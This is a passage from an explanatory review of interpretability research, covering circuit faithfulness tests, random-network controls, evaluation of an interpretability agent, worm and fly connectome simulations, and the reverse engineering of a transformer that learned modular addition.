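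Ordinary language models have no known circuit to compare with, so researchers usually grade a proposed circuit by its faithfulness, meaning how much of the model's behaviour survives when they replace the signals from everything outside the circuit. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compared circuit-finding methods mainly by faithfulness. The best methods estimated each connection's effect, as EAP does, or learned which connections to keep. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that EAP-IG had the best average. *MIB* also tested methods for locating concepts, and the components found by sparse autoencoders (second networks that split activations into more interpretable pieces) did no better than the model's raw neurons.

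Networks with known circuits can also be used to check the faithfulness score itself. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered known circuits by swapping some of their components for others, keeping the size the same. They then compared each circuit's faithfulness with how often it gave the same answers as the full network on new inputs. The result depended heavily on what replaced the signals from outside the circuit. In one InterpBench network, when those signals were replaced with zeros, an altered circuit scored higher on faithfulness than the known one in 71.7 per cent of comparisons. The altered circuits that wrongly scored higher matched the network's answers 61 percentage points less often, on average, than the known circuit. When the replacements came from runs on other inputs, this error occurred in only 1.1 per cent of comparisons.

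Geng and colleagues think the replacements disturb the remaining parts by giving them signals they would never normally receive. As evidence, they restored some of the original signals, which reversed 96 of the 100 wrong choices they had selected for the test. Their own standard of a good circuit may have a similar problem, since they measured agreement with the network's answers while replacing the missing signals with ones from other runs. But this seems unlikely to account for a gap of 61 points, and researchers who use faithfulness to choose between circuits in a language model have no known circuit to check their choice against.

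### Neuroscience's tools on artificial networks

Neuroscientists have proposed similar tests for their own methods. In *Neural system prediction and identification challenge*, Vlachos, Zaytsev and colleagues (2013) launched a public contest called nuSPIC. They designed small simulated networks of spiking neurons, and each network carried out one function. Entrants received a network's complete wiring, could stimulate and record its neurons through a website, and had to work out its function. The organisers wanted to know whether expensive brain-mapping projects would be worthwhile. They cited an older argument by Hopfield and Tank, who found that knowing all the connections and activity in a network of seven neurons was not enough to identify what the network did.

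*Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* recommends testing methods on trained networks whose algorithms nobody knows, rather than on systems with known answers. Researchers who know the answer may credit a method with what they already knew, and systems designed to be understood favour methods that look for simple explanations. A method would earn the top grade only if it suggested a new experiment and the experiment came out as predicted. The paper proposes this approach but reports no trials of it.

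Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) tested lesioning in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*. They used artificial evolution to produce a small network, with 12 inputs and six possible actions, that played *Space Invaders*. It played poorly, averaging 337 points compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for people, but well enough for them to measure what each lesion did.

Fakhar and Hilgetag first silenced neurons one at a time. Two input neurons seemed to matter most, and neuron 0 seemed to contribute almost nothing. When they then cut single connections, the most damaging cut was to neuron 0's connection to itself, even though silencing the whole neuron, which also removes that connection, had done little harm. They traced some of the network's most important contributions to connections through which neurons inhibit themselves or each other. Removing the inhibition on a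 neuron may well do more damage than silencing the neuron.

To deal with such interactions, they lesioned many combinations of neurons and averaged the difference each neuron made, a measure from game theory called the Shapley value. Suppose two units both copy the input, and the output is on if either unit is on. Removing just one changes nothing, so single lesions make both look useless. But removing a unit does change the output when the other is already gone, which is half of the cases averaged, so each unit gets a value of one half.

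This analysis confirmed some conclusions from the single lesions, including the finding that many neurons and connections contribute little, but it changed the ranking. Neuron 0 moved to the top, and the analysis identified a different neuron as the one that hindered the network's performance. A ranking is still a modest result, because it shows how much neuron 0 matters but not what it computes. The method also needs far more computation as the number of neurons grows. Even 20 neurons have more than a million combinations, so Fakhar and Hilgetag had to rely on a sample.

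### Networks with nothing to find

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose signals seemed to track the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. If each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, 1,000 tests will produce about 50 false alarms.

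*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same weakness, and gathers studies that applied popular methods to networks with random weights. Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights and found that pictures meant to highlight the parts of an image that mattered to the network could still look convincing. Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on random transformers and got features that looked interpretable. Other groups obtained circuits and higher-level algorithms from random networks.

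The paper adds experiments with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read some property from a network's activations. The first set of probes classified film reviews as positive or negative using the activations of BERT, a language model. They did better than guessing at every layer, but probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights also did well, and no layer of the trained model gave reliably better results than the random copies.

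A probe can succeed on a random network because the network still turns different words into different patterns of activation, and the probe can learn for itself which patterns go with bad reviews. The probe's success is therefore weak evidence of what BERT has learned. The experiment also doesn't show that BERT has learned nothing about sentiment, since it tested only one way of reading sentiment from the activations.

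Training made more difference for other properties. Probes for parts of speech did better on BERT's middle layers than on the random copies. In another language model, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the model's representations of their names. The initial representations of the words already accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation. Random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent by the last layer, while the trained layers raised it slightly. Comparing the trained model only with guessing would therefore have made its layers seem to add information that was mostly present in the initial representations.

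The proposed remedy is to run the same method on a set of alternative networks and count how many give a result at least as good as the real one. If *k* out of *B* alternatives do, the p-value, which measures how easily such a result could arise under the alternative, is

*p* = (1 + *k*)/(1 + *B*)

With 100 random networks, none of which matches the real result, *p* is 1/101, or about 0.01. If 12 of them match it, *p* is 13/101, or about 0.13, which most scientists would not accept as evidence. Comparing the trained network with copies whose weights are all randomised tests whether training matters at all. Randomising only one block of layers tests whether that block matters, and comparing with a copy saved partway through training can show whether the result depends on what the network learned later.

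*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends that researchers state in advance what they are trying to explain, what kinds of explanation they will consider and how they will measure error. They should then repeat the analysis with different data and settings and report how much the explanation changes. If several explanations fit equally well, they should report all of them.

In response to the objection that the field simply needs better methods, the paper argues that many of the improvements so far, such as limiting how much a probe can learn by itself, are statistical controls that people added one method at a time. It exempts exploratory work, which aims to come up with ideas, not test them. It also rightly calls correcting dead-salmon errors a low bar, because a wrong explanation of a trained network can easily do better than the best explanation of a random one.

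### When an AI agent agrees with the experts

Researchers now use AI agents to interpret networks and need a way to grade the results. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six circuits that people had already analysed. The agent ran experiments on each component, making about 14 tool calls on average, and described what it did. Another model judged whether these descriptions matched the published ones.

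The agent appeared to do fairly well, but its score was hard to trust. There was evidence that it remembered the published analysis of at least one circuit from its training. It could work out others from surface cues. Anyone who knows that a circuit completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" can guess, without an experiment, that some component copies a name. A simpler system that received a fixed set of results and answered in one go scored about as well, so the agent's freedom to design experiments added little to its score.

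The human answers were not always right. A published analysis described one attention head as attending to the previous token, but when Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary passages, the previous token got the most attention only 42 per cent of the time. An agent that correctly reported this could lose marks for disagreeing with the published analysis.

They propose a test that needs no human answers. It checks whether components that an agent describes as doing the same job can replace each other. Another option would be to compile networks from new, unpublished programs, much as Zhou and colleagues used original chip designs. The answer key would be correct, but an agent might still guess the program from what the network does.

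### Cleaner than trained networks

Lindner and colleagues call success on compiled networks "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". A method that needs every variable to have its own place will do well on a compiled network and badly on a trained one. InterpBench's networks are somewhat less tidy, but they are tiny and each runs a single algorithm. They have so few features that Gupta and colleagues did not try sparse autoencoders on them, which leaves one of the most popular methods untested. They are also trained so that nothing outside the circuit affects the answer, whereas ordinary networks, like brains, often contain backup pathways that compensate for a lesion.

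Gupta and colleagues argue that a method which fails on InterpBench will not give faithful results on the largest language models. That is a sensible default, but EAP may be an exception. They suggest that EAP could have done badly because their networks had very small gradients, possibly a result of training them to pass every swap test. EAP's low score may therefore reflect how the networks were trained more than how EAP would do on a language model.

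## Complete wiring diagrams of the worm and the fly

Biologists have come closest to full access to an animal's nervous system in the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* and the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. They have wiring diagrams for the worm's whole nervous system and the fly's whole brain, and in both animals they can switch on chosen neurons with light and watch how others respond.

### What the worm's diagram explained

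An adult *C. elegans* hermaphrodite is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons, which researchers can recognise from one worm to the next. John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published a wiring diagram of these neurons in 1986. To make it, they cut worms into very thin slices, photographed the slices through an electron microscope, and traced each neuron by hand from one image to the next. The diagram shows chemical synapses, where one neuron releases a substance that acts on another, and gap junctions, where current flows directly between two cells.

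The diagram soon helped explain simple behaviours. Martin Chalfie's team used the tracings and a laser that killed chosen neurons to work out how a worm backs away from a touch on the head and moves forward after a touch on the tail. The behaviour was clear and the path from sensory neurons to muscles was short, so the team could test each step by killing the neurons involved.

Nobody could calculate from the worm's wiring diagram how activity would spread through the whole network. The diagram also had a major gap in its coverage of the nerve cord along the worm's belly, which researchers working to complete it pointed out in *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011). Earlier researchers had tried to fill the gap by assuming, without good reason, that a few traced neurons were typical of the rest. The 2011 team thought a wiring diagram was probably necessary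 for understanding a nervous system but might not be sufficient.

### Stimulating the worm's neurons one by one

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) ran a direct test in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measuring how signals spread through the worm's head. They engineered worms whose neurons fire when hit by a particular light and glow more brightly when active. Every 30 seconds they aimed a light pulse of half a second or less at one neuron and recorded the others. Across 113 worms, they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all pairs in the head.

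Only 1,310 pairs, or 6 per cent, responded reliably enough to count as functionally connected. The statistical test was strict, and the evidence on many other pairs was inconclusive. As expected, neurons joined by a direct synapse were more likely to be functionally connected than neurons several steps apart. But a large share of the directly wired pairs passed a separate test for having no functional connection.

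A synapse can be present even when there is no response, because the synapse may be weak or a signal travelling by another route may cancel its effect. Randi and colleagues therefore simulated the worm's network to predict responses with every route taken into account. They used synapse counts to set the strength of each connection and gene activity to guess which connections excite and which inhibit.

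Neuron pairs that the simulation predicted would respond strongly tended to respond more strongly in the worm. But across all pairs, its predictions had an R² below 0, which means they fit the measured responses worse than predicting the average response for every pair would have.

### Signs, strengths and signals without wires

A small made-up circuit shows how much a wiring diagram leaves undetermined. Neuron A has 4 synapses onto neuron C and 2 onto neuron B, which has 3 synapses onto C. Suppose that A excites both B and C and has an activity of 1, and that each synapse passes on one unit of signal per unit of activity in the neuron before it. The direct route then brings C 4 units, and the route through B carries 2 × 3 = 6.

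| Assumption about B | Signal to C through B | Total signal to C |
|---|---|---|
| Excites C | +6 | 10 |
| Inhibits C | −6 | −2 |
| Inhibits C, with synapses half as strong | −3 | 1 |
| Does not respond to A | 0 | 4 |

All four rows have the same wiring diagram, but A's effect on C ranges from strong excitation to mild inhibition. In a network of 302 neurons, uncertainties like these build up along every path.

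*A neurotransmitter atlas of C. elegans males and hermaphrodites* (Wang, Vidal and colleagues, 2024) catalogues the substances that the worm's neurons release. Knowing which substance a neuron releases helps determine whether a connection excites or inhibits, but it is not always enough, because the effect also depends on the receiving cell. Acetylcholine often excites neurons, but the worm's OLL neuron has a receptor through which acetylcholine inhibits it. The neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY with one substance, but it excites AIY overall because it also releases another.

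Randi and colleagues tried to get around the problem by choosing the strengths and signs that best fitted their measurements, while allowing only the connections in the diagram. The fit improved but was still poor. The remaining error may come partly from simplifying assumptions in their fitting method. It could also arise because the worm's neurons were communicating by routes that the diagram does not show.

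Neurons can release small proteins called neuropeptides, which drift through the surrounding fluid and act on any cell with the right receptor. To look for such signals, the team repeated the experiment on 18 mutant worms that cannot release neuropeptides properly. These worms had a smaller proportion of functional connections, and their responses matched the wiring diagram somewhat better.

The neuron RID, for example, has only a few weak outgoing synapses, and the simulation predicted that stimulating it would not affect three types of neuron, URX, ADL and AWB. All three responded strongly in ordinary worms, but weakly or not at all in the mutants. All three also carry receptors for peptides that RID makes. Across the whole head, the team found 53 pairs of neurons that were functionally connected in ordinary worms but not in the mutants. Signals between these pairs were about as fast as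 those between other pairs, although biologists had mostly thought of peptides as slow background influences. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues, 2023) maps this peptide signalling network separately.

Peptides cannot be the whole explanation, because even the mutants fitted the diagram poorly. The response of a given pair also varied between trials and between worms, and sometimes changed from excitation to inhibition. Randi and colleagues think the worm's internal state and recent experience contribute to this variation. The team also held the worms still during recordings, and the added genes slowed their crawling to about a seventh of the usual speed when they were free to move. Some of the mismatch may come from these conditions or from faulty assumptions in the simulation, but neither easily explains why RID's effects depended on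 its ability to release peptides.

### A whole fly brain with one adjustable number

The fly's brain is several hundred times larger than the worm's. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (2024) presented the first complete diagram, from a single female. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* reports that the finished version has 139,255 neurons and about 2.7 million connections, excluding those with very few synapses. Software traced the neurons through electron microscope images, and people then spent 33 person-years correcting its mistakes, according to *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026).

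*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a very simple simulation based on this diagram, which worked surprisingly well given the results from the worm. Every neuron in it follows the same rule. Its voltage rests at −52 millivolts, rises or falls when spikes arrive, and leaks back towards rest. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires a spike and resets. The effect of a spike on the next neuron is proportional to the number of synapses between the two, and software predicts from the images whether the effect is excitatory or inhibitory. The researchers took all the other settings from earlier work and adjusted only one number, the strength assigned to every synapse.

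With the chosen value, one spike can make a resting neuron fire only if it arrives through roughly 160 synapses. Most neurons therefore fire only when several others fire at about the same time.

Shiu and colleagues first simulated activating the neurons that detect sugar. In a hungry fly, these neurons make the proboscis extend, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the proboscis's largest segment. MN9 fired in every simulation. When the researchers randomly shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only 1 of 100 simulations, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring.

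They then used the simulation to predict which neurons can make the proboscis extend and tested 106 neuron types in living flies by switching them on with light.

| Prediction | Proboscis extended | Proboscis did not extend |
|---|---|---|
| Will extend | 10 | 1 |
| Will not extend | 4 | 91 |

The simulation was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent, but predicting "will not extend" every time would have been right 87 per cent of the time, because most types do not make the proboscis extend. It is more impressive that 10 of the 11 types the simulation picked out did make it extend. Over all 164 predictions that the team could check, the simulation was right 91 per cent of the time, or 84 per cent excluding this experiment.

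Some of the predictions were new. Earlier work had suggested that taste neurons called Ir94e attract flies to weak salt. In the simulation, these neurons inhibited MN9, though not enough to stop its response to strong sugar. In real flies, activating them reduced proboscis extension to weak sugar but did not prevent flies from responding to strong sugar.

The same simulation reproduced a circuit that makes flies groom their antennae. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antenna connect directly to a neuron called aBN1, the first with 103 synapses and the second with 78. The simulation predicted that only the first group would activate aBN1, and recordings from flies confirmed this, though a person looking at the diagram would probably expect both groups to activate it. In the simulation, three inhibitory neurons block the second group's signal, and aBN1 responds when they are silenced.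 Nobody had yet tested this explanation in a fly.

The simulation's errors also point to what it leaves out. Every simulated neuron is silent until something excites it, so inhibiting a neuron that is already silent has no effect. In real flies, a neuron called Phantom makes the proboscis extend, perhaps by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron, but the simulated Phantom had no active neuron to inhibit. The simulation also failed on a neuron called Usnea. When researchers disabled a gene that flies need to process neuropeptides, in Usnea alone, the effect on feeding was the same as silencing the neuron. Usnea therefore probably signals with neuropeptides, which the worm's wiring diagram also leaves out.

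The two simulations were tested differently, so their results don't show that wiring explains flies better than worms. Randi and colleagues compared the sizes of responses across thousands of pairs of neurons. Shiu and colleagues mostly tested whether a particular neuron would respond at all, in two circuits with strong, well-known pathways from sensation to movement. They did not expect their simulation to give accurate firing rates.

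### Setting the unknown values by training

A more ambitious approach is to work out the unknown values from what the circuit has to do. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, applied this approach to the part of the fly's brain that detects visual motion. This region repeats almost the same small circuit for each point in the fly's view, so they could build a network of 45,669 neurons and 1.5 million connections from only 64 cell types, assuming that cells of one type behave alike.

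That left 734 unknown values: how quickly each type of cell responds, its resting voltage, and how strong a single synapse is between each pair of types. The researchers set these values much as AI developers set theirs, by training the network to estimate motion in short film clips. They used no recordings from flies. They trained 50 versions from different starting points and compared the ten best with 26 published studies of real neurons.

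Some cells in the fly's visual system respond when light gets brighter, and others when it gets darker. Experiments had established which change 32 of the modelled cell types respond to, and the typical prediction of the ten networks was right for all 32. The best single network got 30 right. The networks also correctly predicted that the cell types T4 and T5 detect motion and that the cells feeding into them do not.

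With random values in place of trained ones, the network was still good at predicting which cells prefer brightening but poor at predicting which direction of motion a cell responds to. Training without the detailed wiring also gave poor results.

The networks also suggested how a T4 cell detects upward motion. The cell receives fast excitation from the centre of its small patch of view and delayed inhibition from a point above. As an illustration, suppose a bright edge takes 50 milliseconds to travel between the two points and the inhibition is delayed by 50 milliseconds. An edge moving up excites the cell at once, and the inhibition arrives 100 milliseconds later, too late to prevent a response. An edge moving down reaches the upper point first, so the inhibition and excitation arrive together and largely cancel. Recordings from flies support this mechanism.

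### When wiring and task are not enough

In some of the 50 networks, however, the T4 cells that should detect upward motion detected downward motion, and in others they did not detect motion at all. The average error on the training task was 5.297 for the networks with the correct direction and 5.316 for those with the opposite direction, a difference of less than half a per cent. All the networks had the fly's wiring and could do the task, so neither the wiring nor task performance clearly showed which mechanism flies use.

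Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied this problem in general. They simulated a "teacher" network that stood for a real brain, then trained a "student" network with identical wiring but different neuron and synapse properties. The student often learned the teacher's task but with different internal activity. Training the student to match recordings from a small number of the teacher's neurons was enough to remove this ambiguity.

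A circuit with two unknowns shows why a few recordings can do so much. Neuron A connects to B and C, which both connect to D. B passes on *b* times A's activity and C passes on *c* times A's activity. The task is for D to match A, which requires

*b* + *c* = 1

The pairs *b* = 0.9, *c* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.1, *c* = 0.9 both do the task. If an experimenter sets A to 1 and records 0.9 in B, then *b* is 0.9 and *c* must be 0.1, although nobody has recorded C. Recording A or D would have revealed nothing new, so the choice of neurons matters. Beiran's 2024 lecture on the theory also covered how to choose them.

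The fly networks behaved in the same way. Lappalainen and colleagues found that networks whose T4 cells detected upward motion also had the right light preferences in two types of input cell, Mi4 and Mi9, while networks whose T4 cells detected downward motion had both preferences reversed. Measuring one T4 cell in a real fly is therefore enough to rule out the wrong settings for all three cell types.

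The remaining ambiguity also depends on how densely neurons connect. The same team trained artificial networks to read handwritten digits, then tried to recover each network's activity from its wiring and task alone. The typical correlation between recovered and true activity was 0.85 when 10 per cent of the possible connections existed and 0.38 when 80 per cent did. Adding even rough measurements of connection strength raised the correlation above 0.9 at every density.

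These results are encouraging for neuroscientists because real neurons connect to few others and some recordings are usually available. But the student networks had every connection that their teachers had. The worm results suggest that connections missing from a diagram can cause problems, since Randi and colleagues had recordings of nearly every neuron in the head and still could not make the wiring diagram fit those recordings well.

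### Newer maps and virtual flies

A diagram of the brain alone leaves out the neurons that control the legs and wings. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (2026) extends the map of a female fly to the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, and covers about 156,000 neurons. It suggests that sensory neurons mainly influence muscles and organs in the same part of the body, through many local loops that longer connections coordinate. The researchers estimate influence from the number and arrangement of synapses, without knowing which ones inhibit, and they stress that these estimates cannot replace experiments. They had identified the neurons on both sides of only 18 per cent of the synapses they detected.

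In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, made with the Janelia research campus. The map contains more than 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Hobbyists soon posted videos of simulated fly brains playing video games. Mineault examined the simulations whose code was available and found that most did not show a working loop from sensation to movement. The creator of one that played the rhythm game *Beat Saber* acknowledged that it had learned only one song and made little use of visual input.

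The company Eon Systems had made a bigger claim earlier in 2026, when it announced that it had "uploaded" a fly and released a video of a simulated brain controlling a virtual body. The announcement, which Human Progress reposted as *The first multi behavior brain upload*, gives the accuracy of the underlying brain model as 95 per cent. That figure matches the result of Shiu and colleagues' proboscis experiment, but their overall result was 91 per cent. Neither figure measures how well the virtual fly walks.

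Two weeks later, Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and colleagues showed why a walking fly is weak evidence. They made a virtual fly walk by connecting its body to a simulation of the *worm's* nervous system. A second network turned the worm's motor signals into leg movements, and they trained it with reinforcement learning, which rewards a network for successful behaviour. Srinivas Turaga, who worked on the visual-system networks, says in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that a random network connected in this way might make the body walk too. Philip Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, agrees that the company's fly is not a full copy.

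Brunton's worm-driven fly is a control, like a network with random weights in a test of interpretability methods. If a worm's brain can also produce the behaviour, the behaviour cannot show that a simulation of the fly's brain is working properly. Shiu and colleagues' original simulation does much better on this kind of test, because it had no trained network to make up for bad wiring and it stopped working when they shuffled the connections.

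Simulations of the worm are still limited. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) covers only a core group of neurons that control movement. Without stimulation, the model's neurons for moving forward settle at higher activity than those for reversing, which fits the worm's tendency to crawl forward.

### With the missing values supplied

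The wiring diagrams lacked the sign and strength of each connection, the speed and threshold of each neuron, the signals that travel without synapses, and the animal's current chemical state. The 2026 review *Connectomes* describes a simulation based on a connectome as "a twin of the wiring, run under assumed dynamics in a single state".

Measuring the missing quantities, or their combined effect, improves prediction. Randi and colleagues turned each measured response into a rule for how activity in one neuron changes activity in another. Simulations based on these rules were better than synapse counts or the simulation based on anatomy at predicting which neurons tend to be active together in an undisturbed worm. But each rule combines every route between two neurons, wired and wireless. It can correctly predict that AVJ will activate AVD without showing which cells carried the signal or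 what the worm gains from it.

The researchers could read every value in the fly networks but still had to find out how the networks worked. They flashed lights at the networks, traced the inputs to single cells and compared versions that disagreed. They also knew what to look for, because biologists had studied T4 and T5 cells for years. The networks predict that a less familiar cell type, TmY3, may detect motion by a separate route, but they do not show why the fly would use a second route. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) inferred from wiring that six other cell types help flies see shapes. Like the prediction about TmY3, this is left for experiments to test.

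The researchers also decided in advance what each circuit was for. Lappalainen and colleagues chose motion detection as the training task, although the visual system does many other things. Shiu and colleagues started with neurons known to detect sugar and a motor neuron known to move the proboscis, then used the simulation to find the path between them. For most of the fly's brain, nobody knows which inputs drive which outputs.

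It is not even clear how to divide the brain into circuits. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (2024) calculates how activity would spread through the fly's wiring diagram if neurons simply added up their inputs. On that assumption, activity stays mostly within small, independent groups of neurons, and stimulating one group barely affects the rest, even though short paths connect almost any two neurons. This still needs to be tested in a living fly by stimulating the groups and recording what happens outside them.

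## A small network that learned modular addition

When researchers build a network to test their methods, they choose its algorithm in advance. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a small transformer that had learned its algorithm in training, and they worked out almost all of that algorithm from the weights and activations. This is still the best-known near-complete reverse engineering of a trained network, although later work has challenged one of its main steps.

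The network had learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks. A 3-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1, because the hours start again after 12. Nanda and colleagues used a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, on which 100 + 20 = 7.

Their transformer had one layer, with four attention heads and an MLP of 512 units. It trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest, as one would expect if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call such a late jump "grokking". Memorised answers don't help with new pairs, so by then the network must have contained a general method.

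### Adding numbers by adding angles

The method treats each number as an angle. On a clock with *p* hours, the number *a* sits *a*/*p* of the way round. The method adds two numbers by adding their angles, and any full turns drop out. With *p* = 7, for example, 3 is 3/7 of a turn and 6 is 6/7 of a turn. Together they make 9/7 of a turn, which points in the same direction as 2/7, so the answer is 2.

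The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. It can't find the point for the sum just by adding the coordinates of the two points. It needs products, as in the standard trigonometric identities:

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*

According to Nanda and colleagues, the attention heads and the MLP together compute these products. The output weights then give each candidate answer *c* a score, which is highest when the angle for *c* matches the angle for *a* + *b*.

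The network does this on several circles at once. On the circle with frequency *k*, each step from one number to the next covers *k*/*p* of a turn. Leaving aside the different weights that the network gives to different frequencies, the score is

score(*c*) = Σ cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*), summed over the frequencies *k*

The table works this out for 3 + 6 with *p* = 7 and frequencies 1, 2 and 3.

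| Candidate *c* | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

The right answer scores 1 at every frequency, while a wrong answer that scores high at one frequency scores low at another. With frequency 1 alone, the right answer would still score highest, but the best wrong answer would score as high as 0.62.

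With 113 numbers, a single frequency leaves a much smaller gap between the scores of the right answer and the closest wrong one. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right answer. At frequency 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so its two scores add up to almost zero. The network used five of the 56 available frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

### What each kind of evidence rules out

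When Nanda and colleagues broke the input weights down into waves, only six frequencies had substantial strength, and later parts of the network made significant use of only five. The attention heads and MLP units were periodic too. A network that had memorised its answers could treat the 113 numbers as unrelated labels, and its weights would then show no periodic pattern as the numbers increase. The periodicity therefore nearly rules out a plain lookup table, but it doesn't show how the network combines the waves.

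If the network uses this algorithm, the MLP's activations should contain ten quantities: the cosine and sine of the angle for *a* + *b* at each of the five frequencies. The researchers found that the output weights use almost exactly ten combinations of the 512 units' activations. In each combination, the predicted cosine or sine explained between 93 and 98 per cent of the variation. A formula with five adjustable numbers explained 95 per cent of the variation in all 1.4 million scores, one for each pair and candidate answer. So the network has already combined *a* and *b* by the time the MLP finishes, and the output weights only compare the result with each *c*.

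Even a very good fit is only a correlation. The waves might have been present in the network without mattering, just as some transistors in the 6502 were strongly tuned to a pixel's brightness without controlling it. Ablation rules this out. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores sharply increased the network's loss (the measure of error that training reduces), while removing any other frequency did no harm. When the researchers removed everything except the five, the loss fell by 70 per cent, so the rest was apparently noise and not a second mechanism. When they removed the ten combinations from the MLP's activations, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability.

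The account was weakest on how the network multiplies. MLP units only add up their inputs and set negative totals to zero, and nobody had explained how that could produce the products in the identities. Nanda and colleagues replaced 433 of the 512 units with formulas, each built from sines and cosines of a single frequency, and accuracy did not change. But these formulas can include plain waves as well as products of waves, so the test did not show where the multiplication happens.

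### Finding the circuit before the jump

Nanda and colleagues also looked for the finished circuit in earlier versions of the network. If a version had only memorised its answers, removing the five frequencies should hardly affect its performance on the training pairs, and early in training it hardly did. But between roughly epochs 1,400 and 9,400 (an epoch is one pass through the training pairs), removing them hurt that performance more and more, although the network still did badly on new pairs. The general method was therefore developing for thousands of epochs before the network's answers to new pairs improved.

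The jump came when the network lost its memorised answers, which had been interfering with the general method. The training included weight decay, which constantly pushes weights to be smaller, and the general method needs smaller weights than memorising does. Without weight decay or something similar, this network never made the jump. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes a later theory by Varma and colleagues in which memorising and general circuits compete on how efficiently they use weights. The theory correctly predicted two new effects, including "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when trained further on too few examples.

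But Nanda and colleagues had to know the final circuit before they could look for it in earlier versions of the network, and they say they could not have predicted when the jump would come.

### Clocks and pizzas

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) names this algorithm the "clock" and reports that very similar networks use a different one. It compares two transformers trained on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had attention fixed to give every token equal weight, which prevented the attention heads from multiplying. Both networks learned the task perfectly and arranged the numbers in circles.

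In the "pizza" algorithm, the network takes the midpoint of the two points on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer. The network can find the line without multiplication by using absolute values, which MLP units can compute easily.

The pizza fails when two numbers are opposite each other. On an ordinary clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 and the midpoint of 2 and 8 are both the centre, although the sums are 8 and 10. The pizza's score at each frequency is the clock's score multiplied by |cos(π*k*(*a* − *b*)/*p*)|, which shrinks towards zero as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle for that frequency. The table shows this effect at frequency 1 with *p* = 7, for four sums that all equal 2.

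| Sum | Clock's score for the answer 2 | Pizza's score for the answer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 + 5 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 0 + 2 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 3 + 6 | 1 | 0.22 |

Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the algorithms apart. When they kept only one circle in the network with fixed attention, the pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in its scores and the clock formula about 75 per cent. That network's accuracy rose from 33 per cent with one circle to 91 per cent with three, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The ordinary network needed only three circles to get every answer right.

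The team could move networks from one algorithm to the other by varying the strength of attention, and some networks apparently used a mixture. Only about a third of the team's one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in nearly perfect circles. Some of the others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, which the team left for later study.

Periodic weights, which had been good evidence against memorising, can't distinguish a clock from a pizza because both algorithms start from circles.

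### Two explanations of the same networks

Clock arithmetic is an example of what mathematicians call a group, a set of operations in which doing one after another always gives an operation in the same set. The 120 ways to shuffle five items are another example, since one shuffle followed by another is always one of the same 120. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks to predict the combined shuffle and proposed an algorithm that covers both this task and clock arithmetic.

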